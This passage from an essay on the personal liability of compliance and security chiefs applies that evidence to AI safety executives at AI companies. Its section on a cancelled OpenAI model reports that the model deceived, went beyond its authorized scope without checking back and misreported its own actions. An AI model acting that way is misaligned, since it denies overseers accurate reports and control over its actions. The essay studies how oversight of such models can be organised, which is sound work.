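In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He rejected the claims about the company's risk disclosures and its first reports of the attack, and held that the law on internal accounting controls covers financial accounting, not computer security in general. He let the SEC pursue its fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website, which described strong passwords and access controls that the SEC said the company lacked.

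According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, security leaders feared that the SEC's use of Brown's warnings would discourage their colleagues from documenting weaknesses. The surviving claim concerned a gap between what the company knew and what it told the public. A company can close that gap by making its public statements more accurate or its internal reports vaguer. Making the reports vaguer is easier in the short run, and outsiders would have trouble noticing the change.

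No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but that November the SEC dropped the whole case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. SolarWinds and Brown released any related claims against the agency (McGuireWoods, *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO*, 2025) and agreed not to seek their legal fees.

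Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* calls the reversal striking because the SEC had earlier indicated that it would go to trial. The agency's new enforcement director signed the filing herself, which suggests a change in policy more than a new view of the evidence. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says that the dismissal was discretionary and does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. A security chief therefore cannot count on future commissioners to take the same view, and even a defendant who wins may spend two years in court.

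### Compliance chiefs who took part, and those who did nothing

American financial regulators have more experience with compliance chiefs. In 2015 Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's enforcement director, said the agency pursued three kinds of officer: those who took part in misconduct, those who misled its staff, and those who showed a "wholesale failure" to carry out their responsibilities. Sullivan's conduct resembled the first two. An officer in the third category can face a penalty without having lied or broken the rules for gain.

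*The Watchdogs Are Being Watched* covers several such cases, most of which ended in settlements.

| Compliance chief | What regulators found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MoneyGram, 2017 | Did not discipline or drop agents despite many reports of consumer fraud | $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters |
| Banamex USA, 2017 | Ignored staff reports that the bank was monitoring money transfers poorly | $70,000 and a ban from banking |
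| A stockbroking firm, 2018 | Did not investigate or report suspicious trading | $15,000 and a ban from the securities industry, with a right to apply to return after three years |

*From *The Watchdogs Are Being Watched* (2018).*

For people who make a living in compliance, the bans probably hurt more than the fines. Personal liability was reasonable in the MoneyGram case because the compliance chief, Thomas Haider, had the authority to terminate high-risk agents. He could have stopped much of the fraud by using that authority, and he accepted responsibility for not doing so.

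Many specialist officers can only advise. Under American securities law, a person can be liable for failing to supervise someone who breaks the rules, and compliance chiefs have had trouble knowing when they count as supervisors. The SEC has said that working in compliance alone does not make someone a supervisor. It considers factors such as whether the officer can hire, reward or punish people and whether she can stop the misconduct. A supervisor also has a defense if the firm had reasonable procedures, she followed them, and she had no reason to think that others were not following them.

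Martin (2015) points out in *Compliance Officers* that, under these tests, the influence over managers that a compliance chief needs to do the job well also makes her more likely to count as their supervisor. She can therefore lower her legal risk by turning down powers that would make her more useful, such as the power to discipline salespeople. Martin argues that officers should answer for other people's violations only if they actually control those people. An officer who lacks such control and does the job badly should be fired, like any other employee, rather than prosecuted.

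Martin's rule would protect an officer like Wells Fargo's risk chief, who had no authority over the branches. But companies could exploit it by giving their compliance chiefs too little power to be held liable, so the rule works only if someone else is held responsible for the misconduct.

### Fear is easier to find than changed behavior

Specialist officers fear liability. Almost half the respondents in a 2017 Thomson Reuters survey on compliance costs called personal liability a continuing concern, according to *The Watchdogs Are Being Watched*. Before sentencing Sullivan, Orrick received 186 letters, at least one signed by more than 50 security chiefs. Some of the writers said security chiefs feared prosecution for simply doing their jobs. Orrick replied that he was not sure the writers understood the facts.

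If security chiefs wrongly believe that Sullivan was tried for a difficult judgment about a bug bounty, they may avoid such programs or leave the profession, even though an honest officer has no legal reason to do either. But the people who wrote to Orrick wanted a lenient sentence for Sullivan, so their letters are weak evidence of how many of their colleagues would quit.

Sullivan's lawyer told the court that the case had encouraged companies to disclose breaches even when the law did not clearly require it, but he was asking for leniency and gave no figures. He and the officers who worry about written warnings may both be right. The Uber case made it riskier to hide a breach from the government, and the SolarWinds case made it riskier to describe a weakness to colleagues. A company could respond by reporting more incidents to regulators and writing down fewer weaknesses beforehand. Counts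 of disclosed breaches would then make liability look beneficial, because public data would not show the drop in written warnings.

Companies buy insurance that covers their directors' and officers' legal costs and many settlements, but these policies usually exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it. Good coverage would therefore help someone in Brown's position defend himself, but would not protect someone who acted as Sullivan did. A security chief may also not count as an officer under the policy, despite her title, and may then have less protection than the finance chief.

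If liability deters candidates, companies should take longer to fill security chief posts after a prominent case, or pay more to fill them, compared with similar technology posts that carry less legal risk. Higher pay alone would not show that liability was the cause, because a wave of cyberattacks around the same time could also raise pay by increasing demand for security chiefs.

### Named duties for British bankers

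Since March 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to give regulators a written statement of each senior executive's responsibilities. The regime covers the chief executive and the heads of important business units as well as the risk and compliance chiefs. If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalize the executive in charge of that area, but they must prove that the executive failed to take reasonable steps for someone in that position. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the executive but repealed that provision before it took effect.

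A business head under this regime cannot easily claim that misconduct in his division was the compliance department's responsibility. The "reasonable steps" test also gives him a reason to keep records of warnings and how he responded, because those records may be his defense. This resembles the last row of the security chief's table, where a written report lowers her risk. But a manager who fears an investigation will also document harmless decisions, which adds paperwork.

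Regulators have used the regime against a specialist who, unlike most compliance chiefs, ran the operation that failed. In 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. When TSB moved to a new computer system in 2018, many customers could not use their accounts. The authority found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its main technology supplier properly.

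When the authority evaluated the regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behavior. But they were answering their own regulator, and the regime had reached every British bank at once, which left no similar banks for comparison. Because it reached insurers only in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later, researchers could make a partial comparison between changes in customer complaints at banks and at firms not yet covered. They would have to exclude complaints about payment protection insurance, which surged before an August 2019 deadline and were unrelated to the new duties.

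In July 2025 the British government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime, partly by reducing paperwork and requiring advance approval for fewer appointments. They intended to keep named executives accountable for particular areas. The complaints about paperwork fit the prediction that liability makes people defensive, but the regime may still prevent misconduct.

### When the officer cannot stop the conduct

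Making a powerless officer liable may have no effect on the person who decides. Suppose a head of sales expects an $80,000 bonus from a doubtful sales practice that carries a 10 percent chance of a $1 million personal fine. If the compliance chief is liable for the fine, she faces an expected loss of $100,000 and wants to stop the practice, but the head of sales loses nothing and goes ahead over her objections. If he is liable instead, his expected loss exceeds his bonus, so he has a reason to end the practice himself.

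Punishing the right person does not always stop the misconduct. If the head of sales stood to earn a $200,000 bonus, he would continue even if the fine fell on him. A compliance chief could deter him by making detection more likely. At a 20 percent chance of a fine, his expected loss would again equal his bonus, and any higher chance would give him a reason to stop. On this view, the compliance chief is more useful for providing reliable information than for taking the blame.

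The case for holding the chief executive or business head liable is that they control the budget, set the targets and share in the profits. One objection is that a chief executive who is liable only for ignoring warnings may prefer not to know, and may let his staff understand that he does not want warnings in writing. The problem of silence would then recur at a higher level. The British test partly answers this objection, because it judges executives by what a reasonable executive would have done, which includes asking about problems.

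A fair division of liability would make the officer liable for hiding or falsifying what she knows, and the person with authority liable for what he does after she tells him. The security chief would be liable for the theft of the card numbers if she concealed the checkout flaw from the chief executive, but he would be liable if she reported it and he launched anyway. An officer with real power, as Haider had at MoneyGram, would also be liable for failing to use it.

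American law already has some elements of this approach. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, and makes it a crime to certify one they know is false. In 2022 the Justice Department began requiring the chief executive and the compliance chief at some companies that settled criminal cases to certify that the compliance program was reasonably designed. A compliance chief who refuses to sign can force a discussion she might not otherwise get, but she takes on a new risk if she signs under pressure.

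The size of a penalty can reflect how much authority the person had. In 2020 the main federal regulator of national banks announced that Wells Fargo's former chief executive would pay $17.5 million over the sales scandal and had accepted a lifetime ban from banking. Its former risk chief would pay $1.25 million.

Dividing liability this way could still produce too many warnings. A security chief who sends the chief executive 200 warnings a year has protected herself from blame for almost anything, but the chief executive cannot tell which few matter. She would be more useful if the company required her to rank the risks and say which launches she would stop. The chief executive would then have to record his reasons for overruling her, and a regulator could later judge both of them on a few specific decisions.

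## Applying the evidence to AI safety executives

An AI safety executive is the senior person at an AI company responsible for preventing serious harm from its models. She might have her staff test whether a new model deceives its users or would help someone make a weapon, then advise the company whether to release it. Like most specialist officers, she usually doesn't run the teams that build and sell the product.

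Researchers have studied people with related jobs, but most were less senior, and few studies measured results. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI," the industry's name for work on making AI fair, safe and accountable. Of these studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Most concerned older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable models. For now, the evidence on other specialist officers is the best guide to what an outsider should ask about a safety executive.

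### Ethics staff at technology companies

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) reports interviews with 17 people, most of them formally responsible for ethics, at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. Nearly all said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Their companies tended to assume that hard problems have technical solutions, that the most talented people will find them, and that the market will reward the best solutions. Ethics staff fitted their work to these assumptions by producing checklists and software tools that engineers would accept. Metcalf and colleagues worried that a completed checklist would persuade people that the ethical questions were settled.

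For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organizations in late 2019. Eleven did this work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it without a team. Interviewees most often described their organizations as acting only under pressure from journalists or regulators.

Ethics staff with official jobs did not have much authority either. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including four who worked on machine learning but not on ethics. Colleagues generally welcomed the ethics staff, but the staff could not require changes before a launch, and product teams often consulted them only after training the model. One director said he had never needed his company's fairness team because the company was "well-managed," although academics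 had repeatedly criticized it for racial bias in its algorithms.

The ethics staff thought that product managers, who set a product's schedule and priorities, had the power to help them. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people who work in product management. The managers thought their job was to uphold standards set by their leaders, not to decide whether a product should go ahead. One said that promotions depended on launching products. Another trusted that colleagues had already approved the AI tools he used, much like the trading managers who may have stopped checking contracts once their bank had a risk officer. If both groups are right about their own jobs, probably only the leaders of these companies feel able to stop a product.

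In the survey, people who reported that their leaders were committed to responsible AI had 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of following each of eight responsible practices. But each respondent described both the leaders and the practices, a weakness also found in the older surveys on ethics programs. Only a fifth of the respondents worked in information technology, so the figures are weak evidence about companies that build advanced models.

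The interviews are also biased by who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or may have had the least to hide.

Conditions have improved in some ways since the earliest interviews. Deng and colleagues found that companies had created more specialized jobs and more regular reviews. But researchers in more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work less priority than building and launching AI. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which gives them little reason to exaggerate the industry's failings.

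### Can she delay a release?

A safety executive who can only give advice is in the same position as Wells Fargo's risk chief, who saw the danger in the branches' sales targets but could not change them. The evidence that authority to change such decisions matters comes mostly from cases and interviews. It is good evidence of how officers without that authority fail, but it does not measure how much harm the authority prevents.

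*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that every AI developer state publicly who can stop the training or release of a model, not just recommend stopping it, and name who is answerable if the company ignores a serious warning. Its example is a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any one station keeps the rocket on the ground.

An outsider can start with the company's safety framework, a published document describing which dangers the company tests for and how it decides what to do about them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's framework had an internal safety group make recommendations but left all final decisions about releases to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designated. Under those rules, a safety executive could block a release only if the chief executive had given her that power, and the chief executive could presumably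 take it back. Companies revise these frameworks, so it is important to check the current version.

Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop, where several groups recommended giving people at many levels a veto that nobody could overrule. Such vetoes could block many safe models. If five people each have a veto and each mistakenly objects to one safe model in ten, independently of the others, they will block 41 percent of safe models (1 − 0.9⁵). The company would then be tempted to choose veto holders who never object. Mistaken objections would do less harm if the company instead let the safety executive delay a release for 30 days unless the board overruled her in writing.

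Her authority may also be limited to public releases, even though a company can give a new model access to its own code and computers long before customers see it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that much less is known about how developers make these internal decisions, and that some researchers suspect formal controls are largely absent.

The best evidence that a safety executive changes what an AI company does would be a dispute in which the executive delayed a launch that the head of product wanted. Some regulatory frameworks require companies to report why they went ahead with a model. These reports would be most useful if they included the safety executive's recommendation, especially when the company rejected it.

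### Who controls her pay, budget and job?

Research on lawyers and sustainability officers suggests, but does not establish, that large stock awards can make an officer less willing to object. Banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the financial crisis, though their boards may have been more careful to begin with. European law protects privacy officers from dismissal for doing their jobs, but nobody has shown how much this changes what companies do with data.

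In the version of OpenAI's framework described above, the person who made final release decisions also decided what resources the safety work received. A chief executive with both powers can avoid unwelcome advice by limiting the testing that might lead to it. If a full set of tests takes 20 days and the safety team gets the finished model five days before launch, it may have time for only a quarter of them. An outsider should therefore ask how much computing power and testing time the team gets, as well as how many people it employs.

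Job security matters because the safety executive may have to oppose the person who can fire her. Ali and colleagues interviewed a man who had started his company's AI ethics work and left because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel launches, with no protection if he did.

A board committee's charter or the AI safety executive's contract could show who can dismiss her, and a listed company may have to disclose her pay. What happens after she makes an expensive objection would be more revealing. If her team then shrinks while the rest of the company grows, other employees may conclude that she was punished for objecting. A reorganization alone is weaker evidence because technology companies reorganize often, and one intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months.

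### What does she know, and what does her profession reward?

The evidence on expertise is mixed. Sustainability officers without relevant experience did badly at companies with poor records but outperformed experts at companies with good ones. The evidence on professional goals comes mainly from the disputed finding that bank risk officers encouraged risky derivatives.

Technical knowledge probably matters more in AI safety, because engineers can explain away a worrying test result to someone who lacks it. In more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, even the people assigned to responsible AI work did not have enough expertise or training.

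But technical careers have their own incentives. One person told Rakova and colleagues that problems with a company's products may not have enough research merit to publish. A safety researcher could similarly gain more recognition for inventing a way to detect deception than for spending a month finding out that a model should not be sold. Someone who expects every problem to have a technical solution may also be slow to recommend abandoning a project. Several ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues described a case where the right answer was not to use AI at all.

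An AI safety executive's career and publications will show what she knows. To learn what her team is rewarded for, an outsider would need its promotion criteria or an example of someone who was promoted after stopping a launch.

### Does anyone outside check the results?

The evidence is strongest for outside checking, because researchers in two fields outside AI measured conduct directly. Having a sustainability officer was associated with less toxic pollution only where regulation was strict, and companies committed fewer violations while an outside monitor was on site. Neither result comes from a randomized experiment, but both suggest that outside checking helps.

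AI companies began to embed outside evaluators in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

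These evaluators could strengthen a safety executive's position. If she finds that a model hides its mistakes, she can tell the chief executive that outsiders have seen the same test and may write about it. But Deng and colleagues warn that evaluators are not truly independent when the company funds or commissions them, because the company controls the terms. The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because examiners have legal powers that METR lacks.

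The arrangements are too new to have much of a record. A real test will come when an evaluator publishes something the company dislikes. It would also help if evaluators disclosed how many passages the company removed and what kind of information they contained.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected the new model to be much better at completing tasks without human help.

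On September 28, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had canceled the launch of its newest AI model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized scope and the other whether it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

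OpenAI had filled the post and carried out the tests, the first two rungs of the ladder of outcomes. It may also have reached the third, because it made a costly decision on safety grounds, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have decided differently without the post.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Under the framework described earlier, it belonged to the chief executive or someone he had designated. Jain may have made the decision, recommended it, or simply explained it to the press.

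OpenAI could have had commercial reasons to cancel the launch. Customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so the head of product might have rejected the model too. OpenAI also lost less by cancelling than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old. But it gave up an improvement it could have advertised, and a company in a greater hurry might have released the model with a warning.

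Suppose OpenAI would cancel six out of ten models like this one without a safety executive, and nine out of ten with one. Six of those nine cancellations would have happened anyway, so there is a one in three chance that the executive made the difference in any one cancellation. The real numbers are unknown, but OpenAI's internal records could narrow them down. The executive probably mattered if the safety team set the passing score before the tests and the product team argued for a release anyway, and probably didn't if the product team found the faults and asked for more time.

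Nobody has shown that the cancellation reduced harm, which would be the fourth rung. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release, but it is unclear whether employees kept using the canceled model. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* noted that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only a little longer for a better model. An outside evaluator could run the same two tests on all three models. If GPT-6.2 Astra behaves much better than the canceled model, the delay probably spared users some trouble, but if the two behave about the same, the cancellation achieved little.

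Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. This case became public after a newspaper reported it, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI often cancels models for safety reasons or had never done it before.

### Where the comparison weakens

Very few companies build the most capable models, which makes statistical comparison almost hopeless. Suppose there are six, and three have a safety executive who can block a release. The strongest evidence that these executives help would be all three companies having fewer serious incidents than any of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The companies would also differ in many other ways, such as how cautious their founders are.

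The worst harms from AI may be rare and irreversible. Suppose five companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that good safety executives would halve this to 1 percent. The chance of five years without a disaster would be about 60 percent without the executives and 78 percent with them, so five such years would be only slight evidence that they had helped. Companies also might not get a second attempt after some AI disasters, as a factory does when it finds too much zinc in its rinse water.

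Outsiders therefore have to judge safety executives mainly by whether they change decisions, and by near misses. Deng and colleagues point out that AI companies lack the organized reviews of failures that other safety-critical industries have. Without such reviews, a company can learn from its own near miss while its competitors repeat the mistake.

AI also changes faster than most of the businesses in the earlier research. In one study, sustainability officers took about three years to show any improvement, while OpenAI released three models in September 2026. A test that a safety executive designs this year may be useless for next year's models. The research can also become outdated, since Rakova and colleagues conducted their interviews about three years before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

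AI law is also new. Privacy officers gained influence when laws were vague and companies feared exposure, and Deng and colleagues found that even the expectation of regulation leads companies to create jobs and spend money on responsible AI. They also warn that some of this compliance may be symbolic. If regulators mostly ask for documents, safety executives could be as busy with paperwork as the Spanish privacy officers.

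Finally, some safety work makes the product better. Customers prefer a model that follows instructions and reports honestly on its work, whereas a new filter at the zinc factory doesn't improve the steel fittings. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used words like "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. A safety executive may therefore find it easier than a sustainability officer to get certain faults fixed, including the ones in GPT-6.1 Astra. Preventing other dangers doesn't make the product better for its user. A model that gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen, for example, is doing exactly what its user wants. A safety executive has real authority if she can hold back a model like that while customers are waiting and a competitor is about to launch.
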